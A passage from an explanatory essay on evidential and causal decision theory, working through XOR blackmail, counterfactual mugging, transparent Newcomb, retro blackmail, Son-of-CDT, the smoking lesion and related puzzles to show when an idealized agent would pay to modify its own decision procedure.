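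The agent in this problem invests in the stock market. It has heard a rumour about the head of a company it owns shares in, and gives a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for complete honesty finds out whether there is a scandal. He also has the agent's source code, and can predict perfectly whether the agent would pay him $100 million on receiving a certain message. He sends the message if exactly one of these statements is true:

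- There is no scandal, and the agent will pay.
- There is a scandal, and the agent will refuse to pay.

The message explains this whole procedure and asks for the money, but it does not reveal which statement is true. The agent's policy and the state of the company together determine what happens:

| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | No message; loses $150 million | Message; loses $100 million |
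| Agent would refuse | Message; loses $150 million | No message; loses nothing |

Once the message has arrived, only the two cells that contain a message are still possible. If the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. An EDT agent therefore pays.

Before the researcher makes his prediction, all four cells are possible, and the agent can compare the rows as a whole:

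V(pay) = −(0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150) = −$100.2 million

V(refuse) = −(0.004 × 150) = −$0.6 million

The agent would pay up to $99.6 million for a commitment to refuse. If there is a scandal, it loses $150 million whether its policy is to pay or to refuse. The policies differ only when there is no scandal, which is nearly always the case, and a policy of paying then costs it $100 million.

#### Why refusing becomes bad news

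The agent's policy does not influence the company and is not correlated with what the company's head has done. Before the message arrives, the probability of a scandal is therefore 0.4% whether the agent would pay or refuse, and committing to refuse is no evidence about whether there is one.

The message changes this because its arrival depends on both facts at once. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a scandal for an agent that has received the message and refuses:

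P(scandal | message, refuse) = P(message | scandal, refuse) × P(scandal) / P(message | refuse) = 1 × 0.004 / 0.004 = 1

For an agent that pays, the same calculation gives 0 × 0.004 / 0.996 = 0.

A stairwell light with two switches works the same way. The switch positions may be unrelated, but if the lamp lights only when exactly one switch is up, anyone who sees it lit can work out the position of one switch from the other. The message corresponds to the lit lamp. Once it arrives, the agent can infer from its own choice whether there is a scandal, even though that choice doesn't affect the scandal.

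Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with smaller sums, in which the agent has heard a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage to its house, and the sender of the letter asks for $1,000. They do not give the probability of termites. If it is p, a policy of paying costs $1,000(1 − p) more on average than a policy of refusing, so this is the most the agent would pay in advance to be able to refuse. The amount of damage does not appear in this formula because the agent suffers it equally often under both policies. It matters only after the letter arrives, when it determines how large a demand an EDT agent will meet.

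In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky (writing as EY) objects to the name "XOR blackmail" because the problem is not blackmail in the usual sense. The sender did not put the termites in the house and does not threaten to do anything if the owner refuses to pay.

#### Self-knowledge and imperfect predictors

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT against similar problems by arguing that an agent with enough self-knowledge will already know whatever its action might have revealed about it. The action then gives the agent no further evidence, so it can choose based on the action's effects. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this defence does not help here. Even an agent that knows exactly how it reasons, and fully expects to pay, will be certain that there is a scandal if it refuses, because the sender is honest and accurate.

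In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares present new counterexamples to both EDT and CDT. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced an earlier version in *New paper* (2017), it wrote that EDT succeeds in the dilemmas that defeat CDT but fails in XOR blackmail.

The perfect predictor does simplify the problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave the case of a fallible one as an exercise. Suppose that the researcher predicts the agent correctly with probability r, whatever the agent would do and whether or not there is a scandal. For an agent that has the message and refuses, the probability of a scandal is then

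P(scandal | message, refuse) = 0.004r / [0.004r + 0.996(1 − r)]

If r is 99%, the probability of a scandal, given that the agent receives the message and refuses, is only about 28%. Scandals are so rare that a wrong prediction is the more likely reason for the message. Refusing therefore costs about $43 million in expectation and paying costs slightly more than $100 million, so an EDT agent refuses and doesn't need a commitment. If r is 99.9%, the probability of a scandal rises to about 80% and refusing costs about $120 million. The agent would then pay the researcher, and beforehand it would have paid up to $99.5 million for a commitment to refuse. The agent switches from refusing to paying at an accuracy of about 99.8%.

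The predictor in the termite letter case can be far less accurate because the demand is so small compared with the damage. If the agent assigns termites a 1% probability, 52% accuracy is enough. The expected cost is then about $10,800 for refusing and about $10,200 for paying, including the $1,000 payment.

#### Switching to CDT

A CDT agent refuses to pay in XOR blackmail because it considers only what its payment would cause. An EDT agent that expects the message from the perfect predictor would therefore pay up to $99.6 million to have its successor use CDT for this choice. In the standard Newcomb's problem, it would pay to prevent its successor from using CDT. Switching to CDT would not help it in transparent Newcomb, Parfit's hitchhiker or mechanical blackmail, because a CDT agent, like an EDT agent, takes both boxes, refuses to pay the driver and pays the blackmailer.

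#### Paying for good news without a predictor

Isaacs and Levinstein agree that XOR blackmail counts against EDT, but they prefer an example that involves no unusual predictor. A prisoner named John knows that his captors have tossed a fair coin and will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. A light flashes once in each of two rounds. Each flash is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads, and otherwise it is green. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is also red. His captors erase his memory between the rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

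Suppose John sees red and does not know which round he is in. If he does not pay, he thinks torture is 90% likely. If he pays, he may be in the second round after a green flash in the first, and his payment would have made some red flashes uninformative. He therefore thinks torture is between 50% and 90% likely. An EDT agent that fears torture enough will pay to get this lower probability, even though paying cannot change the coin.

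Before the first flash, John thinks torture is 50% likely whichever policy he follows, so a policy of paying is no evidence that he will avoid it. Under that policy, he has a 50% chance of seeing red in the first round and paying twice, and a 9% chance of seeing green and then red and paying once. The policy costs him $1.09 on average, so he would give up to that much beforehand for a commitment not to pay. The result depends on how John should divide his belief between the two rounds. On one view that Isaacs and Levinstein discuss, paying does not lower his probability of torture, so he has no reason to pay and no need for the commitment.

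### Counterfactual mugging

In the problems so far, the agent's policy affects what it will probably see. In counterfactual mugging, a coin toss decides what the agent sees, and a good policy would have been rewarded only if the coin had landed the other way.

Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it would have paid the $100 after heads. (Nesov has heads and tails the other way round.)

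Once the coin has landed heads and Omega has asked for the money, the agent gives tails a probability of zero, so its choice cannot be evidence of a $10,000 payment. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so an EDT agent refuses. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same verdict for EDT and CDT. Before the observation, the EDT agent wishes that it would pay, whereas in XOR blackmail it wishes beforehand that it would not pay but does so after the observation.

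Before the toss, both sides of the coin count:

V(pay after heads) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = $4,950

V(refuse after heads) = $0

The agent would therefore pay up to $4,950 to adopt a decision procedure that pays the $100. Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. If it predicts the agent correctly with probability p, the policy of paying is worth 10,000p − 5,050 dollars more than refusing, so the change is worthwhile if p is greater than 0.505. At 99% accuracy, the change is worth $4,850.

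Nesov describes a contract that would have the same effect. The agent promises a third party $1,000 if it ever refuses Omega's request. If the coin lands heads, the agent loses $100 by paying Omega or $1,000 by refusing, so it pays.

In Nesov's problem, however, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, too late to arrange this contract. It could have prepared only by adopting a more general procedure before it knew that Omega would appear. The value of doing so depends on how likely the agent thought such an offer was. If it thought the chance was one in a million, and the new procedure made no difference elsewhere, the change would have been worth about half a cent.

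The new procedure might also lose money in other problems. A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability n and Omega otherwise. Committing to pay Omega then has an expected gain of 4,950(1 − n) dollars and an expected loss of 10,000n dollars, so it is worthwhile only if n is less than about 33%. An agent that knows it will meet Omega can ignore No-mega, but an agent choosing a general procedure can do so only if it has some reason to think Omega is much more likely.

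Nesov adds two details that remove other reasons to pay. First, the agent will never meet Omega again. If the game repeated, paying now could be evidence that Omega would expect payment next time. The LessWrong Wiki reports that Yudkowsky recommends paying in that case. Second, the coin lands the same way in nearly all parallel worlds, if such worlds exist. Otherwise, an EDT agent that cared about those worlds might take its payment as evidence that other versions of it had received $10,000.

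### Which part of the condition fails

The calculations above assume that part 3 of the condition for keeping EDT holds, so the gains must arise because part 1 (the policy does not affect what the agent is likely to observe) or part 2 (the value after an observation depends only on the action taken there) fails. The table shows the probability of the crucial observation under EDT's own behaviour and under the policy the agent prefers beforehand.

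| Problem | Observation | If the agent keeps EDT | Under the preferred policy | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | Box B is full | 1% | 99% | Part 1 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | The agent reaches the city | 1% | 99% | Part 1 |
| Mechanical blackmail, perfect predictor | The letter arrives | 100% | 0% | Part 1 |
| XOR blackmail, perfect predictor | The message arrives | 99.6% | 0.4% | Parts 1 and 2 |
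| Counterfactual mugging | The coin lands heads | 50% | 50% | Part 2 |

In counterfactual mugging, the agent receives $10,000 or nothing after tails, depending on what it would have done after heads. It has no choice to make after tails, so by then it can't make up for a bad policy for heads.

XOR blackmail also breaks part 2, because the value of observing that no message has come depends on how the agent would have responded to one, even though the agent then has no decision to make. An agent that would have paid can infer from the absence of a message that there is a scandal and that it will lose $150 million, while an agent that would have refused can infer that there is no scandal.

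## How timing changes the value of modification

In the previous section, the agent gains by modifying itself before anyone predicts its behaviour. If the chance comes later, EDT and CDT can disagree about whether to take it. A CDT agent gains from a change only while the change can still affect the prediction. An EDT agent can also gain afterwards, as long as it has not learned the prediction and its choice is still evidence of what was predicted.

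### Transparent Newcomb at three moments

In transparent Newcomb with a 99% accurate predictor, the best policy is to take only box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Suppose that the agent can install a procedure that carries out this policy. Let f be the probability that box B is full if the agent installs the procedure, and g the probability that it is full if the agent does not. An unmodified agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, whether it follows EDT or CDT, so

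V(install) = 1,000 + 999,000f

V(keep) = 1,000 + 1,000,000g

The gain from installing is 999,000f − 1,000,000g dollars. An EDT agent finds f and g by conditioning on its choice, and a CDT agent finds them by intervening on it. In the table, q is the CDT agent's probability that box B is full once the predictor has acted.

| When the agent can modify itself | Gain by EDT | Gain by CDT |
|---|---|---|
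| Before the prediction | $979,010 | $979,010 |
| After the prediction, before looking | $979,010 | −$1,000q |
| After seeing that box B is full | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

Installing the procedure before the prediction causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, so both agents set f at 99% and g at 1%. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so.

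Once the predictor has acted, a CDT agent treats the contents of box B as fixed, so it sets both f and g equal to q. The procedure can then only hurt the agent, by losing it the $1,000 in box A when box B is full. If q is 1%, the change costs $10 in expectation.

An EDT agent that has not looked still gains $979,010, provided that the predictor foresaw modifications as reliably as everything else. She might have simulated the agent up to the moment when it decides whether to change. If she asked only what the unmodified agent would do, the change is no evidence about box B, and an EDT agent too loses $10 by making it. But even weak evidence makes the change worthwhile. If g is 50%, the agent gains whenever f is above about 50.05%.

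The same difference appears in Parfit's hitchhiker if the agent makes its promise, faints and wakes with its eyes still shut, not knowing whether it is in the city. If the driver's judgement took account of what the agent would do on waking, an EDT agent would still pay up to $979,010 for a decision procedure that pays the driver. A CDT agent would not want the procedure even for free, because the driver has already decided.

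When the agent sees a full box, f and g are both 1 and the procedure costs $1,000 under either theory. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, credits Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota with an odd exception. An agent that sees a full box B and has until evening to choose could resolve to take one box if the stock market rises that day and both if it falls. If the predictor foresaw this resolution and the market's movement, the full box is now evidence that the market will rise.

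Suppose that a rise and a fall were equally likely beforehand and the predictor is 99% accurate. An EDT agent that adopts the rule then assigns a 99% probability to a rise. It gives up $990 on average from box A by following the rule, but it expects to gain $98,000 from an even-odds bet of $100,000 on a rise. The expected gain exceeds the loss if the agent can stake more than about $1,010. A simple rule to take one box would not help the agent bet, because the full box would then reveal nothing about the market.

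Acting early also has a drawback, because the agent may not know which problem it will face. Schwarz describes Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for agents that would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but agents that would one-box in the original receive $1,000, while those that would two-box receive $1,001,000.

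If an EDT agent will face either the original Newcomb's Problem or Newcomb's Revenge, and the predictions are perfect, it should become a two-boxer in the original if the chance of Newcomb's Revenge is above about 49.97%. Schwarz thinks neither problem is more far-fetched than the other. A reader replies in the comments that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare.

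### An agent that plays its own copy

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma to show how a CDT agent's view of the same change can reverse. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Events happen in this order:

1. The agent may modify itself.
2. Someone makes an exact copy of it.
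3. The agent and its copy may each modify themselves.
4. They play the prisoner's dilemma against each other.

At time 1, a CDT agent expects that if it makes no change, it and its copy will both defect and each get 1. If it installs a rule to cooperate, the copy will inherit the rule and each will get 2. It therefore installs the rule.

If the agent misses this chance, it rejects the same rule at time 3. The copy now exists separately, so the agent treats the copy's choice as fixed, and adopting the rule appears to lower its own payoff by 1. The copy reasons in the same way, and both defect.

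An EDT agent cooperates without any modification, as in the twin dilemma, so the rule is worth nothing to it at time 1 or time 3. The copying need not be perfect. If the two choices match with probability r, the agent expects 2r from cooperating and 3 − 2r from defecting, so it cooperates when r is above 75%. At 90%, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting.

With a weaker match, an EDT agent can behave like the CDT agent. Suppose that, because of differences in their surroundings, the players' choices are only 70% likely to match, as are their modifications, but that a fixed rule installed before the copying would still bind both. An EDT agent that keeps its procedure will defect, which is worth 1.6. At time 1 it can get 2 by installing the rule. By time 3, a single modification can no longer bind both players. The copy is only 70% likely to install the rule if the agent does,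 so installing it is worth 1.4 and the agent refuses.

Soares and Fallenstein describe the CDT agent's reversal as a drift in its "optimization target", meaning its preferences together with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. The agent wants the same things at time 1 and time 3, but it considers only what its action would cause from the present on, and by time 3 it can no longer causally affect the copy's choice. At time 1, it is willing to accept a loss to prevent this drift.

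### Retro blackmail

In the retro blackmail problem, a CDT agent refuses a protective change even when it can make it before anyone has decided to blackmail it. The problem reuses the computer virus case, in which the virus costs the agent and the researcher $150 million each unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. In this version, he has the agent's original source code.

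The agent knows all this. After the researcher obtains the code, but before he decides about the virus, the agent can install a rule never to pay. The researcher knows this and takes it into account when he uses the original code to predict what the agent will do, so an agent that would install the rule is safe.

A CDT agent does not install the rule. The researcher bases his forecast on the agent's original code, which the agent's present choice does not affect. Let v be the CDT agent's probability that the researcher will release the virus. The agent would pay once the virus was running, so keeping CDT has an expected cost of $100 million × v. The rule has an expected cost of $150 million × v, so it is not an improvement for any value of v.

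Soares and Fallenstein note that a CDT agent could consistently be certain that the version of itself in the researcher's forecast refuses the rule. It would then expect the virus with certainty, and would even pay $49 million to keep the rule from being installed.

Before the researcher has any copy of its code, a CDT agent will pay to commit itself against blackmailers who would study its *modified* code. But even this early, it sees no use in protecting itself against someone who uses its original code, because that code comes before every choice the agent makes. According to Soares and Fallenstein, choosing whole policies does not solve the problem either if the agent still ranks them by their causal effects.

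They do not work out what an EDT agent does here, but its decision follows from the same payoffs. Let c be the probability that the researcher releases the virus if the agent installs the rule, and d the probability that he does so if it does not. In millions of dollars,

V(install) = −150c

V(keep) = −100d

The second line uses the fact that an unmodified EDT agent pays once the virus is running. The rule is better if c is less than two-thirds of d. With a perfect predictor, c is 0 and d is 1, so the agent would pay up to $100 million for the rule. If the researcher errs 1% of the time in either direction, the rule is still worth $97.5 million.

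The EDT agent would accept the rule even if the researcher had already decided, as long as it did not know what he had decided. Once it learns that the virus is running, c and d are both 1 and the rule costs $50 million, so the agent refuses it. It also refuses if it thinks its choice gives no evidence about the forecast, because c and d are then equal. This could happen if it learned that the researcher had ignored the possibility of modification.

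The agent does not need to know that it will meet such a researcher. If it thinks there is a 1% chance of meeting one whose prediction would be perfect, the rule is worth $1 million in advance.

### Son-of-CDT

According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself completely at time t will install a procedure that always takes the action that looks best by the causal reasoning available at time t. This procedure, nicknamed Son-of-CDT, is different from FDT.

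Arbital's *Son of CDT* illustrates the effect of timing with Newcomb's problem. Son-of-CDT takes one box if the predictor examined Son-of-CDT itself, but takes both if she examined the original CDT agent and inferred what successor it would build. Any agents that Son-of-CDT builds will use the same cutoff, which is the moment when the CDT agent first wrote its successor's code.

Whether Son-of-CDT ignores its correlation with a prediction depends on whether the modification influenced the prediction, not on when the prediction was made. For example, someone might take a snapshot of the CDT agent today and use it next year to predict the successor's behavior. The prediction comes after the modification, but the modification does not influence it, so Son-of-CDT ignores the correlation. Retro blackmail works this way, because the researcher decides after the agent has had a chance to modify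 itself but relies on its older code.

A comment on *Can you control the past*, an essay about choices that correlate with distant or past events, considers two CDT agents who talk about Newcomb's problem and resolve to one-box from then on. If the predictor made her forecast before they talked, they will still two-box, even if she foresaw the outcome of the conversation. The commenter cautions that Son-of-CDT's behaviour may not be well understood.

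If the predictor in the standard problem has already acted, a CDT agent expects Son-of-CDT to collect $1,000 more than an FDT successor, whatever is in box B. Some people still doubt that the agent would build Son-of-CDT. They point out that it wants its successor to cause the best results, and that an FDT successor would earn more even in problems that began before that successor existed. But the CDT agent does not expect an FDT successor to earn more in those problems.

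If creating the FDT successor prompted the predictor to forecast again and refill the box, the doubters would be right about that successor's earnings. But the new forecast would depend on the successor, so Son-of-CDT would take one box too, and the CDT agent would be indifferent between them. It would strictly prefer FDT only if FDT had some other advantage, such as a reward for using that procedure.

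An EDT agent in the same position would strongly prefer the FDT successor. If the predictor foresaw which successor the agent would build, the agent values FDT at $990,000 and Son-of-CDT at $11,000.

### How similar EDT's instability is

Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is also unstable under self-modification, "for similar reasons", but they don't work through a case in that passage. The reasons are similar insofar as both kinds of agent may want to bind a later self that will have the same goals but judge actions differently. Both may also reject a useful change because it comes too late by their own standard. For example, an EDT agent that is switched on after the blackmailer's virus has started, with that fact already in its memory, would never accept the rule against paying.

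But CDT and EDT agents change their judgement for different reasons. A CDT agent can change its mind without learning anything, because an event such as the copying puts another choice beyond its causal influence. An EDT agent can change its mind when new information changes its conditional probabilities, but the passage of time alone gives it no reason to do so if the available actions and their correlations stay the same. It therefore accepts protection from retro blackmail when a CDT agent does not, and needs no modification to cooperate with an exact copy.

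In XOR blackmail, only the EDT agent is unstable. A CDT agent refuses to pay at every stage, whereas an EDT agent wants to commit to refusing, but stops wanting this once it learns that the message has arrived.

In the stock-market version with a perfect predictor, the commitment is worth $99.6 million even if the researcher has already sent the message, as long as the agent has not yet learned of it. This is true whether or not he foresaw the commitment. He probably sent nothing if he foresaw it. If he expected payment, he probably sent the message, but the agent will keep its $100 million. Once the agent reads the message and believes that he predicted its final choice correctly, the same commitment appears to cost $50 million.

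EDT and CDT agents are more alike in what they want from a successor. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that if agents cannot predict one another, an EDT agent will want its successor to cooperate based on the correlations the original agent had when it made the change. The original agent has no reason to want its successor to help other agents just because the successor later becomes correlated with them. Like a CDT agent, it therefore designs its successor around its own situation at the time of the change.

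## When the choice to modify is itself evidence

The gains calculated so far depend on part 3 of the condition for keeping EDT, which says that the choice to modify provides no evidence beyond what the resulting policy provides. Without this assumption, an EDT agent must also consider what kind of agent would make the change, and the answer may be bad enough news to outweigh the procedure's benefits.

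### The smoking lesion

Brian Skyrms published the smoking lesion problem in 1980. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, some agents have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them a fatal lung cancer 99% of the time. Agents without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking does not cause cancer, and an agent can neither observe nor control whether it has the lesion. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000.

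If smoking would prove that the agent has the lesion and refraining would prove that it does not, the values are

V(smoke) = 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000

V(refrain) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000

These figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and an EDT agent refrains from smoking. CDT and FDT agents both smoke, because the cancer depends neither on what the agent does nor on the output of its decision function.

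Now suppose that the agent can install a rule to smoke, and that it will refrain if it keeps EDT. Let c₁ be the probability of cancer if it installs the rule and c₀ the probability if it does not. Then

V(install) = 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − c₁)

V(keep) = 1,000,000(1 − c₀)

The gain from installing the rule is 1,000 − 1,000,000(c₁ − c₀) dollars. The agent therefore gains only if installing it raises the agent's probability of cancer by less than 0.1 percentage points.

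Very weak evidence is enough to fail this test. Suppose that half of all agents have the lesion, and that 50.1% of those with it would install the rule, compared with 49.9% of those without it. An agent that installs the rule is then 0.196 percentage points more likely to get cancer than one that doesn't. That costs the agent $1,960 in expectation, for a net expected loss of $960. If the two rates were 60% and 40%, the net loss would be $195,000.

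The evidence of a lesion comes from the agent's choice to install the rule, not from the rule. If a technician installed the rule in agents picked at random, having it would be no evidence of a lesion, and each agent that received it would be $1,000 better off. An EDT agent could welcome receiving the rule this way and still refuse to install it on its own. It might also refuse to ask the technician for it, since agents with the lesion may ask more often.

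Acting early can remove the problem when there is a predictor, but not when there is a lesion. A CDT agent would commit to taking one box before the prediction, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that it would reject a commitment not to smoke, even before the cancer spreads, because the commitment would not improve its chance of survival. An EDT agent needs neither commitment, since it already takes one box and refrains from smoking. It might want to commit to smoking, but committing early helps only if agents with the lesion are no more likely to do so than agents without it.

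### When refraining stops being good news

An agent that is already sure it will refrain learns almost nothing from refraining. The probability of the lesion is an average over the two actions:

P(lesion) = P(lesion | refrain) · P(refrain) + P(lesion | smoke) · P(smoke)

As P(refrain) approaches 1, P(lesion | refrain) approaches P(lesion). Suppose the agent thinks the lesion is 50% likely, is 99.9% sure that it will refrain, and would take smoking as proof of the lesion. Refraining lowers its probability of cancer from 50% to about 49.95%, an improvement worth about $490, but the agent gives up $1,000 of enjoyment.

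The agent still refrains, because it compares refraining with smoking and not with its present state of belief. Smoking would raise its probability of cancer to 99%. But the agent needs some reason to believe this. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if everyone follows EDT, nobody smokes, so smoking cannot be correlated with the lesion. The agent's beliefs could be accurate only if it unknowingly lived among agents that use a different decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

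The same difficulty affects the rule to smoke. If no EDT agent has ever installed it, the agent has no record of outcomes and has to rely on a theory of why an agent like itself would install the rule. If the theory is that the lesion makes the rule more tempting, installing it is bad news. If the theory is that the agent would install it after working out that smoking is harmless, and that agents without the lesion would do the same, the rule is worth $1,000.

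### The tickle defence

The lesion affects the agent's choice by making it love smoking. Ellery Eells's appeal to self-knowledge is known as the tickle defence, after the desire (the "tickle") that an agent can notice before it chooses. Once the agent has taken its love of smoking into account, its choice reveals nothing more about the lesion:

P(lesion | desire, smoke) = P(lesion | desire, refrain)

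Suppose an agent notices it loves smoking and concludes it is 90% likely to have the lesion. Its probability of cancer is then 89.2% whether it smokes or not. Smoking is worth $109,000 and refraining $108,000, so an EDT agent smokes.

An agent with this self-knowledge does not need a rule to smoke, because it already smokes when smoking is worthwhile. An agent that does not yet know its desires, but will notice them before anyone offers it a cigarette, can also keep EDT. Only an agent that still will not know its desires when it chooses whether to smoke can gain $1,000 from the rule, and it must then consider what installing the rule would reveal.

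Philosophers disagree about how far introspection can remove such correlations. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* examines models in which an agent's beliefs about its own choice change as it deliberates. Critics have used such models against the tickle defence. Huttegger argues that the defence can work if deliberation is properly understood, though he calls his proposal modest.

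If the defence also works in Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent takes both boxes there. Suppose that the predictor relied only on the agent's inclinations, which the agent can now observe in itself. Its final choice then gives it no further evidence about box B, and taking both boxes earns it an extra $1,000. Before the prediction, however, the agent could foresee this. It would expect $11,000 if it kept EDT and $990,000 if it committed to one-boxing, assuming that the predictor would take the commitment into account, so it would pay up to $979,000 to commit. The self-knowledge that would make EDT stable in the smoking lesion problem would therefore make it unstable in Newcomb's problem.

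The tickle defence does not help in XOR blackmail, because the correlation comes from the rule for sending the message, not from the agent's desires. Under ratification, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed, an agent should take an action only if that action still looks best supposing the agent has decided on it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that paying passes this test, so ratification does not help either.

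### The cosmic ray problem

An action can also be bad news simply because the agent does not expect to take it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that must take either $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of striking the agent and making it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. If the agent learns that this has happened, it must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

Suppose that the agent is almost certain it will take $1. It then believes that it would take $100 only if a cosmic ray had struck it, so

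V(take $100) = 100 − 1,000 = −$900

V(take $1) = $1

The agent takes $1, which confirms its expectation. An agent that expects to take $100 instead regards taking $1 as the sign of damage, so it values taking $1 at −$999 and takes $100. Both expectations are accurate, and EDT's formula does not select between them.

The agent gets stuck with $1 only if it is extremely confident that it will take $1. If it is almost sure to do so, the two options are equally good when taking $100 means a 9.9% chance of damage. Suppose the chance of a cosmic ray is one in a million, whatever the agent decides. Taking $100 then looks better once the agent thinks its chance of deliberately choosing $100 is more than about nine in a million.

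A stuck agent could benefit from an instruction given the evening before. Suppose it can install a rule to take $100. If installing the rule isn't evidence of damage, a healthy agent with the rule will take the $100, and taking it will no longer suggest that a cosmic ray has struck. The rule is worth about $100 and keeping EDT about $1, so the agent gains about $99 by installing it.

But the agent may be just as certain that it would never install the rule unless something had damaged it. Installing the rule is then worth −$900, so it refuses. It would also refuse to give an earlier instruction to install the rule if it regarded giving that instruction as a sign of damage. If installing the rule raises the agent's probability of needing a check-up by d, the gain is about 99 − 1,000d dollars. The change is therefore worth making if d is below 9.9%, a much easier condition to meet than in the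 smoking lesion problem because a check-up is so much less bad than death.

CDT and FDT agents take the $100 regardless of what they have heard about cosmic rays. If someone told a CDT agent that it takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray strikes, it would take the $100 anyway, which would prove the claim false.

In the version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the agent's suspicion that it is damaged gives it a reason to modify itself. If it took the best action, it would conclude that a cosmic ray had compromised it and would pay a large sum to be reset. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this happens because conditioning on an action takes into account whatever might actually have led the agent to take it, even though those causes are irrelevant to what the action would achieve.

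### Options with probability zero

EDT's formula is undefined for an action that the agent is certain it will not take. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn noted in 1977 that a sufficiently extreme starting belief could therefore make an EDT agent do anything. An agent certain that it will take $1 rather than $100 cannot evaluate taking $100, so it takes $1. In Newcomb's problem, the agent likewise takes both boxes or only box B, whichever it is certain it will take.

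As with any other action, if the agent is certain that it will not install a procedure, V(install) is undefined, however useful the procedure would be. In transparent Newcomb, an EDT agent certain that it would never modify itself would pass up a gain of $979,010 without evaluating it. Likewise, an agent certain that it will modify itself cannot evaluate keeping EDT.

An agent that cannot evaluate the alternatives to EDT keeps EDT by default. It does not endorse EDT in the sense defined earlier, because it cannot compare EDT with the alternatives.

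This problem can arise even if the agent has made no mistake. Soares and Fallenstein observe that in a deterministic world, a sufficiently accurate description gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take, so an agent that could predict itself perfectly would have only one option to evaluate.

Certainty can also prevent bad choices. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the only way to stop an EDT agent from paying in XOR blackmail is to reduce its probability of paying to zero, so that it cannot consider paying. They suggest that the tickle defence and ratification can be understood as getting the agent to take both boxes by reducing the probability of one-boxing to zero. They cite the philosopher James Joyce's objection that EDT cannot be the correct theory of rational choice if EDT agents do well only when someone else works out the best action and convinces them that they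 will take it.

One remedy is to give the agent a small chance of taking each action at random. Every action then has a value, but that value depends on what causes the random choice. An unusual action is a sign of damage if a cosmic ray caused it, but not if a random number generator did.

A random number generator can also remove correlations that the agent would otherwise use. Suppose an EDT agent in transparent Newcomb can install the one-boxing procedure after the prediction but before looking at the boxes. If it would install the procedure only on certain outputs of its random number generator, and the predictor could not foresee the output, installing it would be no evidence about what is in box B. The change would then cost the agent $10, as it does when the predictor considers only the unmodified agent.

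### Robots that do not know what they want

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski tries to repair the smoking lesion problem. His agents are robots with two components. One holds the robot's beliefs about the world but has no information about its utility function. The other combines those beliefs with the utility function to choose an action. The robots cannot observe this calculation, so they can learn what they want only from what they do, which rules out the tickle defence.

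Manufacturers have built equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers gain 10 from smoking, while the others lose 1 because smoking costs money. All robots assign −100 to being destroyed. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not the robot smokes. The robots know all this but cannot see the list.

| | Smokes, destroyed | Smokes, survives | Abstains, destroyed | Abstains, survives |
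|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | −90 | 10 | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

Every robot follows EDT but has a small probability ε of acting at random. Robots that dislike smoking do it only at random. If smoke-lovers also smoked only at random, smoking would be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, so they would start to smoke. But if they all smoked, smoking would be nearly conclusive evidence of coming destruction, so they would stop. In equilibrium, they smoke slightly more often than ε, just enough to make smoking and abstaining equally attractive to them.

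According to a commenter's calculations, when half the robots are smoke-lovers, they smoke 1.5 times as often as the others. A robot that smokes is then 60% likely to be a smoke-lover, so for a smoke-lover, smoking is worth −60 + 10 = −50, the same as abstaining. The result changes if more than 90% of robots are smoke-lovers, because smoking cannot then raise the probability of destruction by as much as 10 percentage points. At 95%, for example, smoke-lovers smoke about 53% of the time.

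A smoke-lover that used CDT would always smoke, since smoking gains it 10 whether or not the hunter is coming. Demski argues that updateless reasoning would not help the EDT robots, because there is no earlier state of ignorance from which choosing a policy would give a better result.

#### Would the robots build CDT successors?

A commenter replied that this depends on which policies the robots can choose. If each robot has to write a complete program by itself, Demski is right. The commenter thought that if the program can instead access the robot's true utility function when it runs, there would be an equilibrium in which both kinds of robot turn themselves into CDT agents. There would also be worse equilibria, such as one where the robots that dislike smoking keep EDT and those that like it switch only some of the time.

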